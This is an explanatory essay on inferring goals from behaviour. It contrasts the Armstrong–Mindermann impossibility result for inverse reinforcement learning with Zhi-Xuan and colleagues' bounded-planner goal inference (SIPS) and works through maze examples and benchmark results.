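# Bounded-planner models as a reply to the impossibility of inferring human goals

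## Why can goals not be read from behaviour alone?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which states numerically what the agent wants, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The reward function for chess is easy to write (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but nobody has a ready formula for cleaning a table, so inferring one from demonstrations is appealing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work together with a parallel tradition in econometrics. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery, and improved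 route quality by 16 to 24%.

Some users of these methods only need a machine that copies an expert well. For them, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function matches what the expert had in mind. A match is very important, however, for anyone who wants to help a person get things that she fails to get for herself. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that behaviour does not single out a reward function, even for an observer who has seen all of it and prefers simple explanations. In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues inferred goals by assuming a bounded planner, an agent that searches ahead with limited effort and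 may fail. Whether such an assumption answers the impossibility result or only illustrates it depends on exactly what Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

### The usual assumption about planning

Suppose Nora's employer lets her keep her savings plan or switch to a new one every year, and she always keeps the old one. Her policy, the rule that gives her action in each situation, is "keep". Watching behaviour can reveal at most a policy. Suppose the new plan is better by her own standards, so her reward function gives 0.3 to switching and 0 to keeping. (A goal is the simplest kind of reward function, which pays 1 when the agent reaches it and 0 otherwise.) Suppose also that Nora suffers from inertia and switches only for a gain above 0.5. The inertia is part of her planner, which is whatever turns an agent's reward function into behaviour, including all errors and biases.

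An observer who sees only "keep" has to guess the planner before drawing any conclusion about the reward. In the first work on the problem, researchers assumed an optimal planner. Many now assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, which means that they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability and that their errors are random noise. Skalse and Abate give the formula: in situation s, the agent takes action a with probability

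P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′ and Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking a and acting optimally from then on. The number β sets the agent's reliability. At zero the choice is random, and at high values it is nearly perfect.

Such an observer would wrongly conclude, with great confidence, that Nora likes her old plan. With β at 5, a Boltzmann-rational person for whom switching is worth 0.3 more than keeping the old plan would switch about 82% of the time, and the chance that she would keep it ten years running is about one in 25 million. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier experiments to make the same point, that human errors are often systematic and that repeated errors of one kind distort the inference.

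### The no-free-lunch result

The natural remedy is to infer the planner along with the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. To rule out lack of data as an obstacle, they assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and so can predict everything Nora does.

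"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π. This planner fits a person's behaviour whatever that person wants, so the behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

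One might hope that probabilities would do better than mere compatibility. In Bayesian inference the observer starts with a prior, the probabilities she gives to different reward functions in advance. She multiplies each by its likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour if that reward function were the true one, and rescales the products to get a posterior, her updated probabilities. But the likelihood of a reward function is itself a sum over planners:

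P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The last factor, P(p), is the planner prior, the probability an observer gives each planner before seeing any behaviour. Without it, the sum is undefined.

Nora's case shows how much the inference depends on that factor. Suppose the observer considers two reward functions equally likely, one in which Nora prefers the new plan by 0.3 and one in which she prefers the old plan by 0.3. The observer also considers two planners, an optimal one and the one with inertia, and gives inertia a prior probability of q. If Nora prefers the old plan, both planners keep it, so the likelihood of her behaviour is 1. If she prefers the new plan, only the planner with inertia keeps the old one, so the likelihood is q. The posterior probability that she prefers the new plan is therefore q/(1 + q), which is 9% when q is 0.1 and 47% when q is 0.9. If we replace the planner with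 inertia with a perverse planner that always picks the worse option, and consider it as likely as the optimal planner, the posterior is 50%, the same as the prior. Watching Nora keep the old plan for another decade would not change any of these probabilities.

Armstrong and Mindermann also measure how much harm this ignorance can do, using regret, the reward that a policy forgoes compared with the best possible policy. Whatever policy a helper follows, the person's behaviour cannot rule out some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the maximum possible for any policy under any reward function. The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose observed reward may differ from their true reward. In its example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower gives it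 the maximum reward reading. That reading may be faulty, but if any fault is possible, the faulty reading may instead be the modest one for baking cakes.

The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror world in which good and bad states are swapped, along with the false reports, so that the agent sees the same signals in both. The agent must therefore behave identically in the two worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to the difference between the best and worst possible scores, so the larger regret is at least half that difference. Someone helping Nora has the same problem. If rewards range from −1 to 1, leaving her plan alone could lose her 2, and so could switching it. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

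In the NeurIPS reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper (2018), one referee saw little novelty in this part because the planner just replaces the false report in the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. The referee advised them to emphasise their argument about simplicity, which is where their paper departs from earlier work.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

In no-free-lunch results, an observer who allows every hypothesis learns nothing. The standard remedy, which usually works, is to give simpler hypotheses higher probability, and the observer can then learn a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. This measure does not penalise the planner that ignores its reward function, even though that planner seems contrived.

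Three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function fit the behaviour perfectly but carry no useful information about what the agent wants. The first combines the indifferent planner from Theorem 1 with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second combines a greedy planner, which takes whatever action gives the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for what the person did and 0 for anything else. The third is the double negative of the greedy pair, which reverses the sign of both parts, so the planner seeks the lowest reward and the reward function gives -1 for what the person did. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, an essay on the result, describes the three pairs as saying that people have no preferences, are always fully rational, or are always fully anti-rational.

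The same sign change works on any pair. If (p, R) explains the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that flips the sign of its reward function before using it, because the two sign changes cancel. Each row below yields "keep".

| Explanation | Reward for keeping | Reward for switching | Planner | Advice to a helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pair | 0 | 0.3 | Switches only for a gain above 0.5 | Switch her plan |
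| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Keeps, whatever the reward | Do anything |
| Greedy planner, reward for what she did | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Leave it alone |
| Double negative of the greedy pair | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Switch her plan |
| Sign-flipped reasonable pair | 0 | −0.3 | Switches only for a loss above 0.5 | Leave it alone |

The double negative leads to the right advice here only by accident. A single choice also makes the reward for what Nora did look like an ordinary preference for the old plan. Over a whole life, the same construction rewards her for every wrong turn and lost chess game exactly as it rewards her for her successes.

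Economists have studied a similar reward function. Rawat and Rust show that, under a Boltzmann-style planner, a reward equal to the logarithm of each observed action's probability always fits the data perfectly but generally differs from the true reward. In their setting, however, the planner is known, and observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. When the planner is unknown, observing the agent in more environments may not help.

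The proof that the degenerate pairs are simple constructs them from the shortest pair that explains the policy. Running that pair's planner on its reward function outputs the policy. A few further instructions either wrap the policy in an indifferent planner and attach a zero reward, or turn it into a reward function and attach a greedy planner. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest possible explanation. The sign-flipped pair adds two minus signs to the original, so its length is nearly the same.

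This argument needs a condition on the programming language, because length depends on the language used. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the constructions above add at most c to the length of any pair, for some suitably small number c. They also consider measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. The argument still holds for the indifferent planner under these measures, and it holds for the other two degenerate pairs if planners may read the source code of a reward function. Penalising only a complex planner, or only a complex reward function, does not help either, since each degenerate pair has one trivial part.

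### The half that remains a conjecture

These results are proved, but they establish less than the paper's title suggests. Degenerate pairs lie within c of the minimum length, but the reasonable pair might lie at the minimum itself. If every extra bit of length halves the probability, a gap of ten bits means odds of about a thousand to one, and the theorems don't settle whether such a gap would favour the reasonable pair or the degenerate ones. To conclude that favouring simplicity misleads an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, that the reasonable pair is substantially longer than the shortest one. They call this claim a conjecture and their arguments for it mostly qualitative, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would nearly solve the whole problem.

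The main argument is that a reasonable pair of planner and goals must contain a great deal of detail about bias. Experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, sway what people will pay for goods. A reasonable pair must specify how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of that detail also seems to depend on who is judging. American and Indian subjects explain the same conduct differently, and people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments, about which choices in a standard puzzle are rational. Finally, thousands of years of work on human rationality have produced no simple method for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

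Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, has objected that none of this establishes the conjecture. The reasonable pair might be the shortest way of generating the policy, even if it is enormously complex. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy down would then be to write the reasonable pair, so a search for the simplest explanation would find the reasonable pair first. Kokotajlo adds that the argument proves too much. One can also split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in degenerate ways, such as empty initial conditions and a single law listing everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

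Armstrong replies to the comparison with physics that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting the policy, and simplicity may work perfectly well for that. Even an observer with unlimited data and computing power would still have to take the further step of splitting the policy into wants and errors. On the conjecture itself, Armstrong argues that a reasonable pair yields both the policy and a map of where the person goes wrong, so the pair must be longer than the policy alone unless some short program derives the map from the policy. Kokotajlo answers that this assumes the point in dispute. Armstrong grants that a short derivation might exist, but counts the failure to find one as evidence against it. Another participant suggested using people's own testimony, such as the remark that a more rational version of oneself would be out exercising. Armstrong responds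 that such a remark is also behaviour, and that taking it as sincere and accurate is already an assumption.

Kokotajlo seems to be right on the narrow point, because nobody has shown that simplicity favours a degenerate pair over the reasonable one, and a long record of failure is weak evidence about the length of a shortest program. But the objection does not affect Theorem 1, and it does little to restore confidence in simplicity. Even if the reasonable pair is the shortest, its sign-flipped version is at most a few bits longer, and no observation will widen the gap, because both predict the same behaviour. Two cancelling minus signs are harmless in a physical theory because they leave its predictions unchanged, but a helper that adopts the wrong pair works against the person it is trying to help.

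### What observers must bring with them

Later researchers have mostly accepted the constraint. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Supervised Reward Inference* that a method must either assume a planner or learn one from data. They train their method on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, which provide information that the behaviour alone does not.

People constantly infer each other's goals without being told what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob while holding a very strong hand. She may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confident manner as a sign that his cards are even better. The same action therefore fits two exactly opposite reward functions. Friends who have watched her on other evenings would probably know which goal she had,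 but they would be interpreting those evenings too, using settled assumptions about what people tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such ideas normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that no one can derive from observation alone. The no-free-lunch result applies to human observers as well as machines. Yet people often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. These assumptions must go beyond a preference for simplicity, and people cannot have learned them by observing behaviour.

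## How does the bounded-planner model infer a goal?

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer built on an assumption most people make, that others cannot think everything through in advance. In this model, the agent searches for a plan with limited effort, acts on whatever partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The observer infers the goal from the agent's movements, sometimes even after a mistake has put that goal permanently out of reach.

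The main example is a maze called Doors, Keys and Gems. The agent wants one of three gems (red, yellow or blue). Locked doors block the way, and each key works only once. If the agent uses a key on the wrong door, it may never reach its gem.

### From a goal to behaviour

The model breaks behaviour down into five steps, any of which may involve chance. The agent gets its goal once, and the other four steps repeat at every moment.

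| Step | Probability | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a goal | P(goal) | One of the three gems, each equally likely |
| Update the plan | P(plan given state, previous plan, goal) | Keep the current plan, or search for a way to extend it |
| Act | P(action given state, plan) | Make the next move in the plan |
| Change the state | P(new state given state, action) | The agent moves, picks up a key or opens a door |
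| Observe | P(observation given new state) | The observer sees the new situation, perhaps imperfectly |

The observer sees only the observations, but it starts with a complete list of possible goals and the exact rules of the environment, including what each action requires and what it changes.

In the bounded-planner model, unlike earlier ones, errors come from planning rather than acting. A Boltzmann-rational agent knows the value of every action but sometimes picks a worse one, whereas a bounded planner may have a bad plan but carries it out faithfully. Suppose an agent walks five squares down the wrong corridor. In the Boltzmann model, it has made five separate mistakes, and if each has a probability of 0.1, the whole walk has a probability of one in 100,000. In the bounded-planner model, it has made one mistake in its search, and the five steps follow from that. If the mistake also has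 a probability of 0.1, so does the walk.

This also lets the observer infer the goal sooner. Because the agent does not move at random, a few steps in one direction can be strong evidence for a particular plan, and therefore for a goal.

### A limited and noisy search

The agent's search budget is the number of states it may examine before it must act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw it afresh for each search from a negative binomial distribution with two parameters, r and q. One can picture the agent deciding after every state whether to carry on, which it does with probability q, and ending the search the r-th time it decides to stop. In most of their experiments r is 2 and q is 0.95, so the probability of a budget of n states is

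P(n) = (n + 1) × 0.05² × 0.95ⁿ.

The mean budget is 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 states, and the most likely budgets are 18 and 19. About one search in ten has a budget of fewer than ten states, and about one in 28 has a budget of a hundred or more. The agent therefore rarely makes very short plans, which are of little use, or very long ones, which take too much effort.

Within its budget, the agent uses a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths. A* scores each candidate state s by

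f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g),

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s and h(s, g) is the heuristic, a quick estimate of how far s is from the goal g. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score next. The bounded planner chooses at random, with probability

P(expand s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ),

where "expand" means to examine a state and see where it leads, and γ sets the amount of noise. If two candidates differ in score by 1, the agent expands the worse one about 0.005% of the time when γ is 0.1, the usual setting, and about 12% of the time when γ is 0.5. The formula has the same shape as the Boltzmann rule for actions, but here it governs what the agent thinks about next.

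When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the state it selected last. The quality of that path depends heavily on the heuristic. In the maze, the usual heuristic is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the agent and the gem, ignoring walls and doors. A step towards the gem leaves the score unchanged, because the cost so far rises by 1 and the estimated distance falls by 1. A step away from it, perhaps to fetch a key, raises the score by 2. With γ at 0.1, the search follows the direct route as far as it can and considers the detour only when no state with a better score is left. If the budget runs out before then, the agent sets off without noticing that it needs the key.

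Budget and heuristic are separate limits on an agent, roughly its effort and its competence. An agent with an excellent heuristic may plan well on a small budget, while one with a poor heuristic may search for a long time before finding a good plan.

The agent follows a partial plan without further thought until the plan runs out or the agent reaches a state the plan doesn't cover. It then draws a new budget, searches from its current state, and adds the result to its plan. In one illustration, the agent finds a plan of two actions, carries out both, then searches again at the third time step and finds three more. Replanning after surprises lets the agent cope with some randomness in the environment and some errors in its model of the environment.

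A bounded-planner model can also include errors other than planning errors. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) extends the approach to mistaken goals and actions as well as mistaken plans. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses a limited search to estimate the cost of each action, and the agent then chooses among the actions by a Boltzmann rule. This restores some noise in the choice of actions, in addition to the errors from stopping the search early.

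### Running the planner in reverse

To infer a goal, the observer asks how likely each goal would have been to produce what it has seen. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a goal is proportional to

P(goal) × Σ Π P(observation | state) P(state | previous state, action) P(action | state, plan) P(plan | state, previous plan, goal).

The product runs over time steps, and the sum runs over every sequence of states, actions and plans the agent might have gone through. There are too many sequences to add up, so Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) approximates the sum with a particle filter, which tracks a limited number of weighted hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives. Each hypothesis is a simulated agent with its own goal, plan and history.

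Gordon (2020), in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, compares the model's inference to watching a friend cook in order to help. You guess the next few steps, perhaps heating the oven and making dough for an apple pie, and keep only the guesses that fit what your friend does. Once your friend has made the dough, you can rule out everything but baked goods, and you guess a few steps further.

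SIPS first samples goals from the prior. At each new observation, every simulated agent takes the next action in its plan, and SIPS runs a new search only for those whose plans have run out or no longer apply. This saves most of the computation. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the main method that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare with SIPS, must compute in advance what a perfect planner would do for every goal. In Gordon's article, Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, explains that to infer someone's goal "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

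SIPS then multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation, given the simulated agent's current position. It assumes that the observer sees the agent's position with an error of 0.25 squares in each coordinate. If a hypothesis places the simulated agent one square away from the real one, its weight therefore falls by a factor of about 3,000 relative to a hypothesis that places the agent correctly, and it keeps falling for as long as the simulated agent stays off course. The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that share it, divided by the total weight of all hypotheses.

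After a while a few hypotheses carry almost all the weight. When this imbalance becomes too great, SIPS resamples by drawing a new set of hypotheses in proportion to their weights, which duplicates good hypotheses and drops bad ones. Resampling may also drop the true goal if the agent's early steps seemed to lead to a different one. SIPS therefore follows it with "rejuvenation", which tries to change each hypothesis in one of two ways. It may propose a new goal, favouring goals that look close to the agent's current position, and simulate a new history for it. Or it may keep the goal, go back to about when the simulated agent diverged from the real one, and plan again from there. An acceptance rule keeps a goal from gaining probability merely because SIPS proposes it often.

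Sampling is unnecessary when there are few hypotheses. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes a version of SIPS that assigns one particle to every combination of goal and belief.

### The wasted key

In one of the mazes, the agent's goal is the blue gem, which lies behind more than one locked door. To reach it, the agent must collect two keys at the bottom of the maze. Instead it picks up a different key, walks past the door to the red gem, and at step 19 turns towards the first door on the way to the blue gem without collecting the two keys it needs. At step 21 it unlocks that door with its only key and can no longer reach any gem.

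SIPS assigns similar probabilities to the three gems when the agent picks up the key. It discounts red when the agent passes the red gem's door, and rates blue the most likely goal from the turn at step 19 onward, even after the failure. It does so because of the heuristic it assumes the agent uses, which in this run was walking distance through the maze, ignoring doors. By that measure, the squares beyond the first door look promising to an agent that wants the blue gem. Many simulated agents with that goal stop searching there, before discovering that they will need another key, and head for the door as the real agent does.

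The run used 30 hypotheses per goal, each a simulated agent. Suppose, as an invented example, that all the agents fitted the earlier steps equally well, and that 12 of those seeking blue now turn towards the door, along with one seeking yellow and none seeking red. The probability of blue is then 12/13, or 92%. None of the agents seeking blue would have gone near the door if they had planned perfectly, or if their heuristic had counted the keys they still needed.

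Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning concludes that the agent most likely wants the red gem. The method assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent and discounts the future, so a gem loses a tenth of its value for every step it takes to reach. Suppose that a step forward brings two gems nearer, leaving one 5 steps away and the other 20, and that the only alternative is a step back. With the reliability parameter at 5, as in this run, the agent steps forward with a probability of 64% if it wants the near gem, but only 53% if it wants the far one, because the step changes the far gem's discounted value less. The method therefore treats every such step as evidence for the near gem, although it is equally sensible for both, and in this maze this favours red. When the agent unlocks the door to the blue gem, the method cannot recognise a shortsighted attempt to get it, since a Boltzmann-rational agent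 would know that the move puts every gem out of reach. After that, every action has zero value whatever the goal, so the probabilities stop changing, with red still the most likely.

Plan recognition as planning, an older approach from automated planning research, fails in another way. For each goal, it adds the actions so far to the shortest way of finishing from the current position, then compares the total length with that of the best plan from the start. A goal's probability is proportional to exp(−β × extra steps), so with β at 1, as here, each extra step divides it by about 2.7. The method penalises blue because the agent failed to collect the keys at the bottom, and blue's probability does not rise even when the agent turns towards the gem. Once the key is gone, no goal can be reached, so the method defaults to giving all three gems the same probability, including red, which it had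 already ruled out.

The researchers designed these trajectories to illustrate mistakes, so they demonstrate what SIPS can do, not how often it succeeds. However, the result does not depend on one maze or one heuristic. In a second failed attempt, run with the row-and-column distance as the heuristic, SIPS converged on the blue gem slightly before the failure. Inverse reinforcement learning again inferred red, and plan recognition inferred yellow, the only gem still within reach.

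SIPS also does well when the agent merely backtracks. In another maze, the agent opens a door, then turns back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. SIPS at first rates the yellow gem as the most likely goal, but switches to blue when the agent turns back. Inverse reinforcement learning favours yellow for longer because it assumes the agent's actions are noisy, and a noisy agent is quite likely to undo what it has just done.

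### Accuracy and speed with a matching planner

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured accuracy in the maze and three other environments. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid. In Block Words, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker pursues one of 20 combinations of attacks on up to ten servers. Taxi has 125 possible states, the maze and Block Words have about 100,000 each, and Intrusion Detection has about 10³⁰.

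Some of the test trajectories were optimal. The bounded planner generated the rest with the same parameters that SIPS assumed (r = 2, q = 0.95, γ = 0.1), so for those the observer started with the correct model of the planner.

For comparison, they ran two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The unbiased version estimates the value of actions by sampling states at random, up to 250,000 times. The oracle version samples only states that appear in the test trajectories. This requires knowing in advance where the agents will go, so no observer could do it in real time, but it shows how the method performs when computation is not the obstacle. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first three-quarters of the way through the trajectory, and its average computing time per step.

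| Environment | Possible goals | SIPS | Unbiased baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | 0.74 (0.86 s) | 0.33 (154 s) | 0.80 (7.0 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 (4.2 s) | 0.56 (64 s) | 0.96 (2.1 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 (28 s) | 0.05 (1,069 s) | 1.00 (6.0 s) |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 (2.6 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 0.86 (0.12 s) |

SIPS clearly beats the unbiased baseline everywhere except in Taxi, but mostly because the baseline cannot finish its calculation in the larger environments. The baseline's scores of 0.33 in the maze and 0.05 in Intrusion Detection are what guessing would achieve. In Taxi, where the baseline can finish, it is both faster and more accurate than SIPS. The times are only a rough guide, since the two methods ran in different programming languages on different computers, but SIPS also visited far fewer states in the maze, about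 2,100 compared with the baseline's 250,000. In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan has since reported speeds of 10 to 75 actions per second for SIPS on a single processor.

The oracle baseline is a better test of the planner assumption. Three-quarters of the way through a trajectory, it ranks the true goal first more often than SIPS does in all four environments. But a quarter of the way through the maze, SIPS ranks the true goal first in 74% of cases, against 44% for the oracle. At the three-quarter point, SIPS also gives the true goal a higher average probability than the oracle does in every environment except Taxi.

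Even on the non-optimal trajectories alone, where SIPS had the right planner and the oracle had the wrong one, the oracle was ahead at the three-quarter point in every environment except Block Words. An exact calculation with the right planner would, on average, do at least as well as any other method given the same observations. SIPS therefore probably fell behind because it approximated that calculation with only ten hypotheses per goal, or because the oracle had seen the trajectories in advance. These runs also left out rejuvenation, which is hard to tune and slows SIPS down, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found it necessary to handle the failed plans in the maze.

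Plan recognition was generally the most accurate method. On the non-optimal trajectories, it ranked the true goal first at the three-quarter point in 83% of cases in the maze, against 70% for SIPS, and in every case in the other three environments. It needed more computation, taking about 330 seconds per step in Intrusion Detection where SIPS took 27. But plan recognition assumes that every goal stays within reach, and this does not reduce its accuracy in most of these environments because they do not allow irreversible failures.

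## Does assuming this planner answer the impossibility result?

Reading Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model as an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann is an interpretation, since they do not present it as a reply to anyone. They cite the no-free-lunch result once, in a sentence that lists six works on inferring goals from imperfect behaviour, and say that they build on those works. Still, the model can easily be restated in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms.

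### The model as a planner-reward pair

The planner p is the whole search routine, including its heuristic and its settings r, q and γ. The reward function R is the goal. Together they yield a policy in the form of a probability for each possible path, because the budget and the search involve chance. The agent's next move also depends on a plan it made earlier, but Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this by letting a "situation" include everything that has happened so far.

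The observer uses the simplest possible planner prior, giving one planner a probability of 1 and all others 0. The sum over planners, which was undefined without a prior, then reduces to the single term P(π | R, p), and the observer has to infer only the goal. The second half of Theorem 1 covers this case: if a planner can produce a policy, at least one reward function makes it do so. There may be many such reward functions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues limit the candidates by listing the possible goals in advance.

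These choices remove the degenerate pairs and the sign-flipped pair. The table shows them applied to the agent that wasted its key on the way to the blue gem.

| Explanation | What the agent wants | How it plans | Assumption that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Takes this path whatever it wants | The search depends on the goal |
| Greedy planner, reward for what it did | To make exactly the moves it made | Takes the highest immediate reward | The goal is one of three gems |
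| Sign-flipped pair | To avoid the blue gem | Prefers the plans that look worst | γ is positive |

The value of γ determines how strongly the search depends on the goal. Suppose one candidate state is a step towards the gem and another is a step away, and their scores differ by 2. With γ at 0.1, the planner favours the better state by about 485 million to one. With γ at 100, it favours it by only 1.02 to one, and the agent's path reveals almost nothing about its goal. A planner with a very large γ is therefore nearly as indifferent to the goal as the planner in Theorem 1. But an agent with a very large γ wanders, so an observer who sees an agent walk straight to a door can reject that setting. No path is evidence against the indifferent planner of Theorem 1, so the observer can exclude it only by assumption.

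The goal list similarly helps rule out the greedy pair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' formal language for goals allows numerical reward functions as well as simple conditions such as holding a gem, so someone could use it to write something very close to a reward for each move the agent made. But in the maze experiments, the list contains only three gems.

The sign-flipped pair is harder to notice. The planner examines a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is low for promising states. If we reverse what the agent wants, f becomes −f. If we also replace γ with −γ, the probabilities stay the same, because (−f)/(−γ) = f/γ. An agent that hates the blue gem and favours the options that look worst to it therefore takes each path with the same probability as an agent that wants the gem and favours the options that look best. Assuming that γ is positive lets the observer conclude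 that the agent wants what it walks towards, though the assumption seems like mere convention because γ measures noise.

### The setting that behaviour cannot test

An observer can use the agent's behaviour to test most of the planner's other settings. With q at 0.8 instead of 0.95, the mean budget is 8 states instead of 38, so the agent makes shorter plans and gets stuck more often. An observer unsure of q can watch the agent in several mazes. If its behaviour in each maze is twice as likely under 0.8 as under 0.95, ten mazes move the observer from even odds to about a thousand to one in favour of 0.8.

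The two signs of γ, paired with opposite wants, fit the agent's behaviour equally well in every maze, so watching it never changes the odds an observer gives each sign. An observer who starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the positive sign will still be at 99 to 1 after ten thousand mazes. The sign also affects what help the agent needs, which is another key if it wants the blue gem and someone to lock the door if it hates it.

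A commenter on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* uses a chess program to illustrate the problem. The program looks for the move with the highest score. Suppose a programmer rewrites it to give wins negative scores and look for the lowest score, then runs it on a machine that stores positive and negative numbers the opposite way round. The same wires are active in the same pattern as before. The commenter asks in what sense the program itself, rather than our description of it, could be rational or anti-rational.

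### What remains ambiguous inside the model

Even with γ positive, the wasted key could plausibly mean that the agent wants the blue gem and plans badly, or that it wants only to open the first door and plans well. In the invented count used earlier, 12 agents seeking blue and one seeking yellow turned towards the door. If 27 of 30 agents seeking the door also do so, adding the door to the list as a fourth goal lowers the probability of blue from 92% to 30% and makes the door the most probable goal at 67.5%.

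The agent's behavior is unchanged, and the door was excluded before only because the original list omitted it. With the door on the list, blue stays ahead only if the observer considers it more than 2.25 times as likely as the door before the agent moves. Most people probably would, since they know that treasure is usually worth having and doors usually lead to something else. But their knowledge of what agents tend to want did not come from this maze.

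Further observation would help up to a point. An agent that wanted only the door should lose interest once the door is open. In another maze with enough keys close by, only an agent that wanted the gem would go on to take it. However, a more elaborate goal can fit each new observation. For example, the agent might want the gem when keys are close and the door when they are not. If we keep adding conditions like this, we end up with the greedy pair's reward function, which rewards whatever the agent does in every situation.

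A preference for simple goals can stop this. Because the planner is fixed, the reward function can't be simplified by moving its complexity into the planner, so "the blue gem" is preferred to a long list of conditions. This preference still doesn't settle whether the goal is "the blue gem" or "the first door", since the two are about equally short.

### An answer or an example?

There is a good case that the model answers the impossibility result. Theorem 1 rules out inference only when the observer assumes nothing about the planner, so it doesn't apply to an observer with good grounds for a planner prior. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair" and hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and reward, together with enough data, will make inference possible. They think noisy rationality assumes too much and simplicity too little. The bounded planner falls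 between the two. It has only four settings, yet it lets an observer recover a goal from a failed attempt. It is also a psychological claim, which researchers can test by giving volunteers a goal and seeing how they plan. Researchers can then use the results to interpret people whose goals they don't know.

One can argue just as forcefully that the model illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that an observer needs normative assumptions, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied some. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's principle that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. Here, an observer needs that premise to get from a person's behaviour to a reward function, which specifies what a helper should bring about. Experiments on volunteers still need such a premise, because the experimenter has to assume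 that the volunteers want the goal they agreed to pursue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to stating one when they write that machines must understand people's failures and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired". This rule is sensible, but observing someone's path through a maze could not establish it.

Armstrong had already given a short version of this reply in 2019, in the comments on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*. A commenter suggested assuming that human values are simple and that people are quite good at fulfilling them. Armstrong replied that this assumption would go badly wrong if it meant noisy rationality. He added that a proper account of bounded rationality and the full set of human biases might work, but only because "you've already put all the hard work in".

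Both sides accept the theorem and the experiments, so a new proof or another maze experiment won't settle the matter. The model doesn't contradict the theorem, and its inferences are only as good as the grounds for the prior. In his own list of related results, *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong treats the matter as one of degree and asks how few assumptions an AI would need to infer people's values correctly.

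### Agreement with human observers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support their planner by comparing SIPS's goal inferences with people's. In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal every six steps in ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed. Across all ten, the correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the oracle version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. For the trajectory in which the agent turns back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the planner in SIPS is similar to the one people attribute to others.

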